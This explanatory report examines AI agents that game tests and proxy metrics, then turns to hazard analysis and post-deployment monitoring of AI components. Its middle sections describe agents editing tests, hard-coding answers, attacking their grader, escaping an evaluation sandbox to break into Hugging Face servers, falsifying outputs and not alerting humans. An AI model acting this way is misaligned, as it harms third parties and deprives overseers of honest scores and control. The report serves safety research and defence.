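Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, whereas Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. Both results can be right, because cheating on an impossible task in a large project takes some skill, and a stronger agent is also more likely to build features that work together. There were exceptions to the trend in ImpossibleBench, where Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

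### Instructions and permission to stop

Clearer instructions can greatly reduce cheating on simple tasks. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one of the looser prompts, but only 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. With that same prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

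*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested instructions against cheating on 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest version listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but it rose in four models. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test system. Forbidding known shortcuts may therefore push an agent towards unlisted ones.

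Offering the agent an acceptable way to give up can work better. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise found that an option to give up reduced cheating by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but had little effect on the others or slightly increased their cheating.

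### Length, access and other agents

Longer programs leave more room for undetected faults. In SpecBench, the gap at the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. The worst gap was 21 points among systems with fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. But length explains only about a fifth of the variation, and Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. They suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated project before it can find a shortcut.

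In ImpossibleBench, allowing models several submissions raised their average pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised their average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. A developer who tracked only the ordinary pass rate would see an improvement and miss the increase in cheating.

Restricting access to the tests has a more predictable effect. Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench cut successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer real tasks because they could no longer learn from the tests. Making the tests read-only restored performance on real tasks and blocked edits. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, and less with GPT-5 and o3, which also cheated without changing the test files. Read-only access is therefore a sensible default, with a person approving any change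 to a test, and hidden tests are useful as a final check.

Agents can also pick up cheating from each other through a shared work record. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still cheated.

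### Bad specifications or misdirected optimisation

A sceptic could argue that many of these agents were given bad instructions. A human contractor might also improvise if given contradictory tests and told to make them all pass. GPT-5's results on the puzzles support this view, since one clear paragraph of instructions cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%.

In an earlier version of the Incident-Arena tasks, used during development, Claude Opus 5 broke into the machine that graded its work and ran its own code there. Fu and colleagues blame their own environment, which left out criteria the agent needed to submit its work successfully. The missing criteria explain why the agent had difficulty better than they explain the attack, which was far outside the job of repairing a service.

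Bad specifications also cannot explain why models behave so differently on the same tasks. In Gray Swan's scenarios, rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% across models. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed more than half of the conflicting tasks even when instructed to stop. If an agent reports a contradiction, the developer can correct the test, but if the agent disguises it, the developer may unknowingly ship the fault.

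The two explanations are often compatible. Dharna and colleagues trace much surprising behaviour to objectives that capture only part of what people want. A gap in the specification makes a shortcut possible, and optimisation makes the agent likely to find it. Developers can close some gaps with clearer instructions, but no test suite for a large system can cover every combination of features. The SpecBench compiler, for example, had a sound specification and sound tests, but the search program chose the worse compiler because it evaluated candidates only on the tests the agent could see.

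The sceptic is more persuasive in arguing that not every unfinished repair or faulty combination of features is gaming, since most of the temporary repairs in Incident-Arena and many of the gaps in SpecBench look like ordinary errors. Better checks after a restart and more realistic tests will help more in these cases than telling the agent not to cheat.

### Reports from everyday use

Outside of experiments, the public evidence consists largely of complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering, but nobody has verified the events. Many more of the reports (1,566) concern agents that did more than the user asked.

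These counts don't measure how common test tampering is in practice, because they come from user complaints. Users may not notice that an agent has edited a test if the test then passes.

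## The July 2026 evaluation incident and channels for reporting broken tasks

AI companies test how well their models can attack computer systems before deciding which safeguards a released model needs. Such an evaluation is a safety-critical workflow. It has to measure what the model can do while containing it so that no one is harmed. The AI component is the agent under test, and the component metric is the agent's score.

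In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that the attack worked. Some tasks have no honest solution because their flaws cannot be used to reach the flag.

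OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but some agents that were stuck found ways to exchange messages and get online. By 13 July, they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day.

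*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

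### What the agents were after

In its first statement, in July, OpenAI said the models had been trying to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that most seemed more interested in how OpenAI would score them. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn about the scorer and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' work. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully and say the two motives were often hard to separate.

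Other evidence points to the scorer. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held back because they had read the benchmark's paper and expected a grader to reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They then looked for a way to make their answers appear legitimate and searched Hugging Face for clues about the grader.

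OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. The attack gained them nothing, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). If the agents had known that those flags would pass, they might not have attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have recorded passes on tasks that nobody could solve honestly.

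The attack did not raise the score, so it does not strictly meet the definition of a proxy optimisation failure, but the model's training comes closer. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI was therefore rewarding a habit that made the model more dangerous to test. This may have contributed to the July attack, but OpenAI has not shown how much.

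### Containment, measurement and reporting

The break-in was a failure of containment, and the evaluation also stopped being a valid measurement, because agents that OpenAI wanted to assess separately were sharing their work and already knew the answers. At least 96 of the records Wijk and colleagues examined, about 7%, contained outputs that agents had falsified, apparently as small trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors use different records from those the investigators received.

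Earlier scores may be unreliable too. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which would be at least 269 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version. But OpenAI says that before the incident its models had failed to produce a correct answer to only 198. If the estimate holds for OpenAI's version, models had passed at least 71 tasks without using the intended flaw. The estimate may instead be too high.

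The third failure was that nobody at OpenAI learned from the agents which tasks were faulty. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Some of them may just have been very hard, but with a list of them, OpenAI's staff would have known where to look.

Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and others reported problems to the message board instead. Many had recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

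These findings have limits. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report.

### OpenAI's account and its critics

OpenAI blames the incident on reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It also concedes that the evaluation ran without the safeguards it uses in its products. In later tests, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

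OpenAI had not applied its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning to these evaluations. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The system as it existed in July would probably have done worse, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

More monitoring does not help if staff fail to act on alerts. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, another alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

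In *What Happened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's security, infrastructure and supervision all failed, and that there had been no meaningful supervision to begin with. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), the engineering professor Daniel Alabi criticises OpenAI for judging the model's intent only at the start of the test. He wants a new assessment whenever a long-running agent gains an ability or a tool. This would have been useful in July, when the agents' access grew over several days.

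OpenAI has since isolated its test systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. Responders to the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also expanding its use of training graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

OpenAI is introducing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These rules address the 27 June decision more directly than extra monitoring does. METR wants independent researchers to investigate incidents like this one. According to The Decoder, a full investigation would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. The investigation by Wijk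 and colleagues covered neither question.

### An experiment with a reporting channel

Agents might cheat less if they had an approved way to report a broken task. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested this in August 2026 with nine programming problems whose tests were faulty. Most of the problems accept any valid answer, but their tests accept only one, so an agent could write a correct program and still fail.

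Agents had a tool for sending a report to a human reviewer, a written policy against reward hacking, both, or neither. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each of these four conditions, for a total of 360 runs per condition. Gomez counted a run as reward hacking if the agent wrote expected answers into its program or edited the test files.

| Model | Neither | Channel only | Policy only | Both | Runs with a report (both) |
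|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 38% | 31% | 24% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24% | 29% | 31% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 22% | 11% | 7% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38% | 11% | 9% | 0% | 42% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 9% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| All eight | 23.6% | 15.0% | 9.7% | 5.3% | 26.4% |

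Combining the channel with the policy reduced hacking by 78% and eliminated it in every model except the two from Google. It had no detectable effect on the share of problems solved or the cost per run. A short instruction not to cheat was less effective. It lowered the overall rate to 16.9% but doubled Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate to 49%.

Editing a faulty test is sometimes closer to a repair than to cheating. In 30 of the 85 hacking runs without either measure, the agent edited the tests but also wrote a correct program. With such runs excluded, hacking still falls from 15.3% to 3.6%, a reduction of 76%, so the result hardly depends on how one classifies them.

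The policy accounts for much of the improvement. Adding the channel alongside the policy reduced hacking runs from 35 to 19, while agents filed 95 reports, so most of the reports probably came from runs in which the agent would not have cheated anyway. They were still useful, because the reviewer could learn from them what was wrong with the test. Gemini 3.5 Flash filed no reports when it had both the policy and the channel, so its small improvement cannot have come from using the channel.

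Gomez argues that reporting replaces cheating, since only 2 of the 154 runs with a report also involved hacking. Agents hacked in 10% of all runs where the channel was available, so one would expect about 16 such runs if reporting and hacking were unrelated. The difference supports Gomez's argument, though less strongly than the raw figure appears to.

The design also makes it hard to say how much the channel itself contributed. Its instructions told agents that reporting is "always preferable to gaming the tests", and some other wording differed between conditions. Gomez had also dropped six models that hacked in fewer than 8% of runs without help, so the 23.6% starting rate is higher than it would be for a broader selection of models. The study used only nine problems, so the size of the effect on other tasks is uncertain.

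### False reports

Of the 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the defect. However, the experiment did not measure how often agents report a sound task as broken, because every problem on which they could file a report was defective. Gomez ran nine sound problems, but only without the reporting channel. Gomez also writes that some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports concerned problems with no catalogued defect, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's count of 43 accurate reports out of 43.

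False reports could outnumber correct ones even if agents rarely report sound tasks, because most real tasks are sound. Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks, 20 of them defective, and its agents report 26% of the defective tasks and 2% of the sound ones. Reviewers would receive about 5 correct reports and 20 false ones. Training could make this worse if the grader rewards reports without checking them, because an agent could then earn the reward by declaring any difficult task broken.

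### Whether a channel would have prevented the break-in

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both the incident and the experiment, and in the experiment the policy alone stopped it from cheating. But Gomez did not test the research model behind most of the attack. The agents in the experiment also worked alone for at most 20 minutes, whereas many in the incident worked for days and influenced one another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval. A reporting channel would have had to counteract such encouragement.

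The tasks also differed. Gomez's agents could report a faulty test and still submit a correct program, but an agent with an impossible ExploitGym task had no correct solution to submit. ImpossibleBench is closer evidence, because it found that GPT-5 cheated far less on impossible tasks once it could ask for human help. ExploitGym's instructions already told agents to use only the intended flaw, but the agents had no approved way to stop.

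Gomez suggests that a report could have revealed the agents' mistaken belief about the grader to a human, who could have corrected it. Correcting it might have prevented the break-in, but if the agents had been told that any correct flag would pass, they would also have been invited to submit the flags they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI would have done better to withdraw the impossible tasks and repair the grader. Even if thousands of agents had filed reports, staff could have managed the volume by grouping the reports by task, since there were only 898 tasks. Staff would also have needed to verify the reports, because agents willing to falsify records of their work could falsify reports too.

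## Finding the failure before deployment

A reporting channel helps only after an agent has started work on a broken task. Engineers can find many faults earlier, on paper or in a simulator. Early design changes are also cheaper than late ones, according to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), a paper on a tool that warns operators about leaks. But checking that a component meets its specification is not enough. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to hazards.

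System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of searching for such hazards. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her colleagues developed it because accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as designed. An analyst using STPA starts from the harm and works back to the decisions, by people or machines, that could cause it, whereas in the older failure mode and effects analysis the analyst considers how each part could break. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps.

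### An alarm filter for a chemical plant

Suppose a chemical plant has a reactor like the one in Thomas's training exercise in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*. It contains a toxic catalyst and produces heat, so it needs constant cooling. Sensors raise about 60 alarms an hour in the control room. Most are trivial, and operators overlook some that matter, so the plant buys an AI filter that decides which alarms to show the operators.

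The supplier trained the filter on two years of records, counting an alarm as important if an operator had acted on it. The filter reads temperatures, pressures, flows and the position of the emergency cooling valve. It can delay or hide an alarm, and it can raise the limit at which a sensor triggers one. The plant's managers have limited it to ten alarms an hour. The component metric is the number of alarms per hour, provided the filter still shows at least 95% of the recorded alarms that operators acted on.

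### Losses and hazards

The analyst first lists the losses, meaning outcomes that the people involved will not accept. In Thomas's exercise, these are deaths from toxic exposure and economic loss. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. A toxic release is one hazard. For the filter, the analyst would add another, in which the reactor is overheating and no operator knows.

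"The filter breaks down" is not a hazard, because it describes one component. The handbook warns that naming components this early makes other causes easy to overlook, such as a filter that works as designed while the reactor overheats. Wind direction may determine whether a release kills anyone, but it isn't a hazard either, because engineers can't control it.

Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, which here is that an operator must learn that the reactor is overheating in time to cool it. The number of alarms per hour is not in any of these lists. It matters only because it affects what operators notice, which the supplier does not measure.

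### The control structure

The second step is a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. Each controller has some way of choosing its actions and a "process model", its picture of the current situation. The plant's diagram would contain roughly this information:

| Controller | Actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set the alarm cap and staffing | Alarms per hour |
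| Operators | Open the emergency cooling valve, stop the reactor | The alarms that the filter shows |
| Filter | Show, delay or hide alarms, raise alarm limits | Sensor readings, valve positions, responses to the alarms it showed |
| Automatic shutdown | Stop the reactor | Temperature, compared with a limit |

As the last column shows, nobody sees the hidden alarms, so nobody can tell the supplier that one of them mattered. When the supplier retrains the filter on new records, every hidden alarm will count as unimportant because no operator acted on it. Meanwhile, the managers will see the number of alarms falling.

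An AI component's place in the diagram can also depend on how people use it. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to software that warns of sepsis in premature babies. The software officially supports doctors' decisions, but if a hospital required doctors to use it, it would in effect control them. The alarm filter has similar power over operators, because they can't respond to an alarm they never see.

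### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst works out when each action in the diagram would be unsafe. The handbook gives four possibilities, shown here for the action "show an alarm".

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The filter does not show the high-temperature alarm while the reactor is overheating and nobody has responded |
| Taken when harmful | The filter shows 30 trivial alarms while operators are trying to cool the reactor |
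| Taken at the wrong time | The filter shows the high-temperature alarm after it is too late for emergency cooling to work |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The filter clears the alarm while the reactor is still overheating |

Each entry has to include the circumstances, since hiding an alarm is often right. The analyst keeps an entry even if another safeguard, such as the automatic shutdown, might prevent the accident. This guards against the reasoning behind Uber's test cars, whose layers of protection each depended on another one working.

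As with hazards, the analyst can reverse each entry to get a requirement. The first becomes a requirement that the filter show the high-temperature alarm within ten seconds if the reactor is overheating and nobody has responded.

### Loss scenarios

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. A controller might fail physically, follow a bad decision rule, receive an unsafe command or have an incorrect model of the situation. A safe action can also fail to take effect, for instance if the filter shows the alarm on a page that no operator has open.

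The filter could fail to show the high-temperature alarm because it uses the emergency cooling valve's position as an input. In most recorded emergencies, operators had opened the valve after the first alarm, and further alarms followed. The filter therefore learned to treat high temperatures as important when the valve is open. If nobody has noticed the overheating, the valve is still closed and the filter hides the alarm.

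The filter's permissions could have the same effect. Suppose a temperature reading hovers around its limit and keeps triggering alarms, so the filter raises the limit. If the automatic shutdown uses the same limit, the reactor will get hotter before the alarm sounds and before it shuts down.

The cap creates a third scenario, in which a pump fails and sets off dozens of alarms within a minute. The first ten use up the hour's allowance, so the system suppresses the high-temperature alarm, which comes eleventh.

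The filter could pass the supplier's test in all three scenarios, so the analyst needs tests that measure something else. Asking a question about each route helps to find them.

### Which inputs exist only because a safeguard has already acted?

The analyst records who or what produces each input and when. A temperature reading exists whether or not anyone has reacted to it, but an open emergency valve, an acknowledged alarm or an urgent repair order usually means somebody already knows about the danger.

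The matching test is to remove or delay these inputs. Suppose the company has records of 300 dangerous episodes from all its plants, and the filter shows a relevant alarm at some point in 288 of them (96%). If the testers end each record at the moment someone first responded, the filter shows a relevant alarm in only 210 (70%). Scoring a sepsis model only on predictions made before treatment uses the same idea.

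As with the sepsis model, a lack of early data may explain some of the 26-point drop. To estimate how much, the testers can train a second filter without the suspect inputs and give it the same shortened records. If it finds 255 of the 300, the shortened records contained the information and the original filter was not using it.

Deleting an input from a finished model is quicker but less reliable, because the model may behave oddly when given a blank that never appeared in its training data. None of these tests will detect a shortcut that didn't come from a safeguard, such as a site code. To find those shortcuts, testers have to compare the model's performance across subgroups, as radiologists did for patients with and without chest drains.

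### Which permissions touch a safeguard or the score?

The analyst lists everything the component can do, including actions nobody expects it to take. Testers then force each action in a replica of the workflow, instead of waiting for the component to choose it, and record both its score and the harm it causes.

If the filter has five permissions and the testers simulate 12 dangerous states of the reactor, trying every permission in every state takes 60 runs. Any run in which alarms per hour fall while the reactor gets hotter reveals a possible proxy optimisation failure. Trying every sequence of two actions takes another 300 runs, and longer sequences soon become too numerous to test.

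Such a run proves that the failure is possible, but a trained filter might never produce it. Staff can still act on the result, because removing a permission the filter does not need has little downside. The test also depends on an accurate replica. If the automatic shutdown and the alarms share a temperature limit in the real plant but have separate limits in the replica, the testers will miss the most dangerous action on the list.

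An agent that writes its own code is harder to test this way because nobody can list all its possible actions in advance. The replica also needs strong isolation, since OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026.

### Which limits can be met by dropping safety work?

Delays, quotas and fallback modes all deserve this question. The test is to tighten the limit in steps and measure harm at each one. For example, the plant could run 200 simulated emergencies with real operators at each setting of the alarm cap:

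| Alarms allowed per hour | Emergencies in which operators responded in time (of 200) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 184 |
| 20 | 188 |
| 10 | 171 |
| 5 | 122 |

The component metric improves all the way down the table. Protection holds steady or rises slightly at first, perhaps because operators have fewer distractions, and then falls. The results support a cap of 20 or 30, or a rule that exempts high-temperature alarms from the cap, whereas a manager who saw only the alarm counts would choose a cap of five. The testers would have to run the exemption as well, since operators might face a flood of alarms if many sensors qualified.

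### How many dangers a test needs

The difference between 184 and 188 in that table could easily be due to chance. Real dangers are rare, so even a large test can contain too few of them to support a conclusion.

Suppose a filter catches all n dangers in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the dangers are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3/n. Showing that it is under 1% takes 300 dangers without a miss. One miss among the 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

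*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without heart monitors. None of the first 100 patients has a cardiac arrest, but by the same rule, the true risk could be as high as 3%.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, in the context of drug safety, that the rule also applies to subgroups. For a safety alarm, the most important subgroup is the unrecognised cases. The hospital in the opening example had 20 such patients in every 10,000, so it would need the records of 150,000 patients to find 300. Replaying one pump failure 300 times in a simulator would not be a substitute, because the results would not be independent.

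Comparing two versions of a component takes a different calculation. If their expected sensitivities are P₁ and P₂, with average P, the number of dangers needed for each version is

n = [1.96√(2P(1 − P)) + 0.84√(P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂))]² / (P₁ − P₂)².

The two constants give a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. *Evaluation of microcapillary culture method for the isolation of Leishmania aethiopica parasites* used a formula of this form to plan a comparison of two laboratory methods. By this formula, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes about 200 dangers per version. Smaller differences require many more cases. In an example from *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024), distinguishing 95% accuracy from 90% takes 435 patients in each group.

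Testing both versions on the same cases can roughly halve the number of cases needed. Monti and colleagues need 438 patients for this paired design, compared with 870 in two separate groups. *Accuracy and economic evaluation of screening tests for undiagnosed COPD* describes a plan to recruit about 1,080 people and compare several screening tests for lung disease on all of them. By its calculation, 1,040 people, about 166 of them with the disease, would be enough for an 80% chance of distinguishing a sensitivity of 91% from one of 80%.

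Paired comparisons are easy with software because engineers can run the old and new alarm filters on the same recorded emergencies. They should keep these recordings away from whoever tunes the filter, as with held-out tests for coding agents. But a recording can't show how operators would have responded to different alarms, so measuring harm still requires a simulator or a trial.

### Measuring the added safety margin

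An imperfect component can make a workflow safer. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes this argument against a laboratory safety benchmark whose creators judged AI models unfit for use because none identified more than 70% of hazards. In Radpour's example, a researcher alone notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards, compared with 20% for the researcher alone. Radpour therefore wants benchmarks to measure the safety margin that an AI adds instead of its accuracy in isolation.

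This is the right quantity, and it corresponds to S, the harm that a component prevents. But the 6% is correct only if the researcher's and the AI's misses are independent. Of every 100 hazards, the researcher misses 20 and the AI misses 30. The AI adds nothing if its 30 include all of the researcher's 20, and the two together miss nothing if its 30 include none of them. An AI with 70% accuracy can therefore add between zero and 20 percentage points, and only testing both together will show how much.

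Radpour recognises that correlated mistakes are the most dangerous kind, particularly when people defer to the AI. Even with independent mistakes, the assistant would make the laboratory less safe if relying on it led the researcher to notice fewer than a third of hazards herself.

The calculation also assumes that operators can catch emergencies the AI misses. With the alarm filter, operators see only the alarms it shows them, so both have to succeed. Suppose operators respond in time to 80% of emergencies without the filter and, with fewer distractions, to 90% of those the filter shows them. A filter that shows 95% of emergencies raises the overall share answered in time to 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. One that shows 70%, like the filter in the test with shortened records, lowers it to 63%. The filter has to show at least 89% of emergencies to improve on having no filter.

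Radpour's view that false alarms are a minor problem compared with missed hazards may hold in a quiet laboratory, but it does not hold in a busy control room or on a hospital ward.

### Assurance arguments

Test results still have to support a decision about whether to use the component. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends an assurance case, a structured argument that connects evidence to a claim about safety. Bloomfield and Rushby write that accidents in modern aircraft have come from inadequate safety requirements, not from software that failed to meet its requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not deal properly with the failure of a single sensor. A component that does well on a badly chosen metric has the same kind of fault.

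A measured claim differs from a useful one. The supplier can measure that the filter showed 96% of the alarms operators had acted on, but the plant needs to know that operators will hear about an overheating reactor in time. To get from the first claim to the second, the supplier has to argue that the alarms operators acted on in the past resemble the ones they will need in future, and the assurance case has to state that argument openly.

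A reviewer can then attach a "defeater", a specific doubt about a step in the argument, such as that the filter recognises important alarms by the open cooling valve. Either the supplier must refute it, for example with the shortened records, or the plant must accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby want the case to keep refuted doubts, since later reviewers may have the same ones. They consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers in assurance, and a supplier that writes its own case is exposed to both.

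They also argue that random testing and attempts to provoke bad behaviour give very low confidence in machine-learning components, because nobody understands in detail how they work. They suggest adding a guard, a simple, thoroughly checked device that limits what the component can do. In the plant, a fixed rule could show every alarm above a certain temperature, regardless of the filter's output. A second AI filter would be a weaker safeguard, since engineers cannot assume the two would fail independently.

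Bloomfield and Rushby argue from experience and do not test whether assurance cases catch more faults than ordinary reviews. An assurance case also can't help with a doubt that nobody raises.

### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448, an international standard published in full in 2022, applies similar ideas to cars. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which means avoiding unreasonable risk when nothing has broken but the design cannot cope with a situation, or when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. Manufacturers have to identify situations that could make the vehicle behave dangerously, change the design or restrict its use, and then test it. They also have to look for dangerous situations they do not yet know about and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard addresses problems like Uber's one-second pause, where the software did what its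 engineers had intended.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Manufacturers derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, and they have to consider whether the training and test data suit those requirements. They also prepare an assurance argument and plan how to monitor the component after release.

Neither document provides a score that would establish safety for every component. A manufacturer could therefore follow the process and still use a poor proxy, unless someone questions whether the measured claim supports the useful one.

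### Evidence that hazard analysis finds such faults

The most detailed real example comes from Google, which in December 2024 described an analysis of a program that allocates computing resources. When a service regularly used less than its quota, the program reduced the quota. Engineers had worked hard on the rule for setting new quotas. The analysis drew attention to the rule's input, usage figures from a complicated calculation that the engineers understood less well. If a figure was too low, the program would work as designed but leave the service without enough resources.

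This happened in 2021, when the program received a wrong figure for a critical service and set its quota far too low. The change took effect only after several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody was notified, and the result was a significant outage. The fault involved both an input and a limit, though Google does not describe the program as AI. Google also does not say that the analysis came before the outage, so the example shows that STPA can explain such a fault, but not that it would have predicted it.

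Google (2025) reports that it has since used STPA to find hundreds of scenarios in other systems, with a few engineer-weeks of work per analysis, and that its engineers have fixed problems before they caused incidents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites an earlier Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose discovery at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". These results are encouraging, but they are the company's own judgements, with no count of how many problems an ordinary design review would have found.

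For AI systems, the best evidence is the study by Rismani and colleagues, which covered the sepsis software, an insulin-dosing agent and image generators. In the sepsis project, they found that developers could choose the wrong clinical variables as inputs and produce a misleading model. They also found that a doctor could misdiagnose a baby by trusting or misreading an imperfect alert, a hazard that testing the model's accuracy alone would not reveal.

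The study identifies hazards that could arise, but does not report a component that had raised its score at the expense of safety. The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the results against published research and expert opinion, a check that works better for known hazards than for new ones. The study did not compare its method with another.

The available comparisons come from people with a stake in the outcome. Leveson (2003) judged STPA more complete than fault tree analysis, in which engineers trace an accident back through combinations of failures. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found gaps in standard STPA when engineers apply it to machine learning, and reported that its proposed extension worked better on an automated vehicle.

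STPA also does not estimate how likely a hazard is, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes, so a team with hundreds of scenarios needs another way to decide which to test first. Instructors at Google found that engineers need time, practice and expert guidance to draw good control structures. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's values and assumptions, and suggest that several people work separately and then compare their lists.

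An analysis can also go out of date. Rismani and colleagues found that retraining, updates and wider use can outpace the safeguards around an AI system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards must match a model's actual capabilities at all times. A single review before release cannot guarantee this. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues classified 262 papers on validating AI agents in *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) and found that only 14 dealt mainly with whether the evidence stays valid over time.

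## Finding the failure in operation

A hazard analysis can go out of date, so operators also have to monitor a component after release. Software can report the component's score every day, but harm is rarer and takes longer to appear.

### Silent running

Before switching on an alarm, a hospital can let the software score patients in real time while hiding the results from staff, as researchers did with Epic's sepsis models. This catches practical faults, such as laboratory results that arrive later than they did in the training data. It also produces a record of what staff notice unaided. The hospital can't collect that record once the alarm is on, because an alert may prompt the same order that would otherwise show a doctor had recognised the illness.

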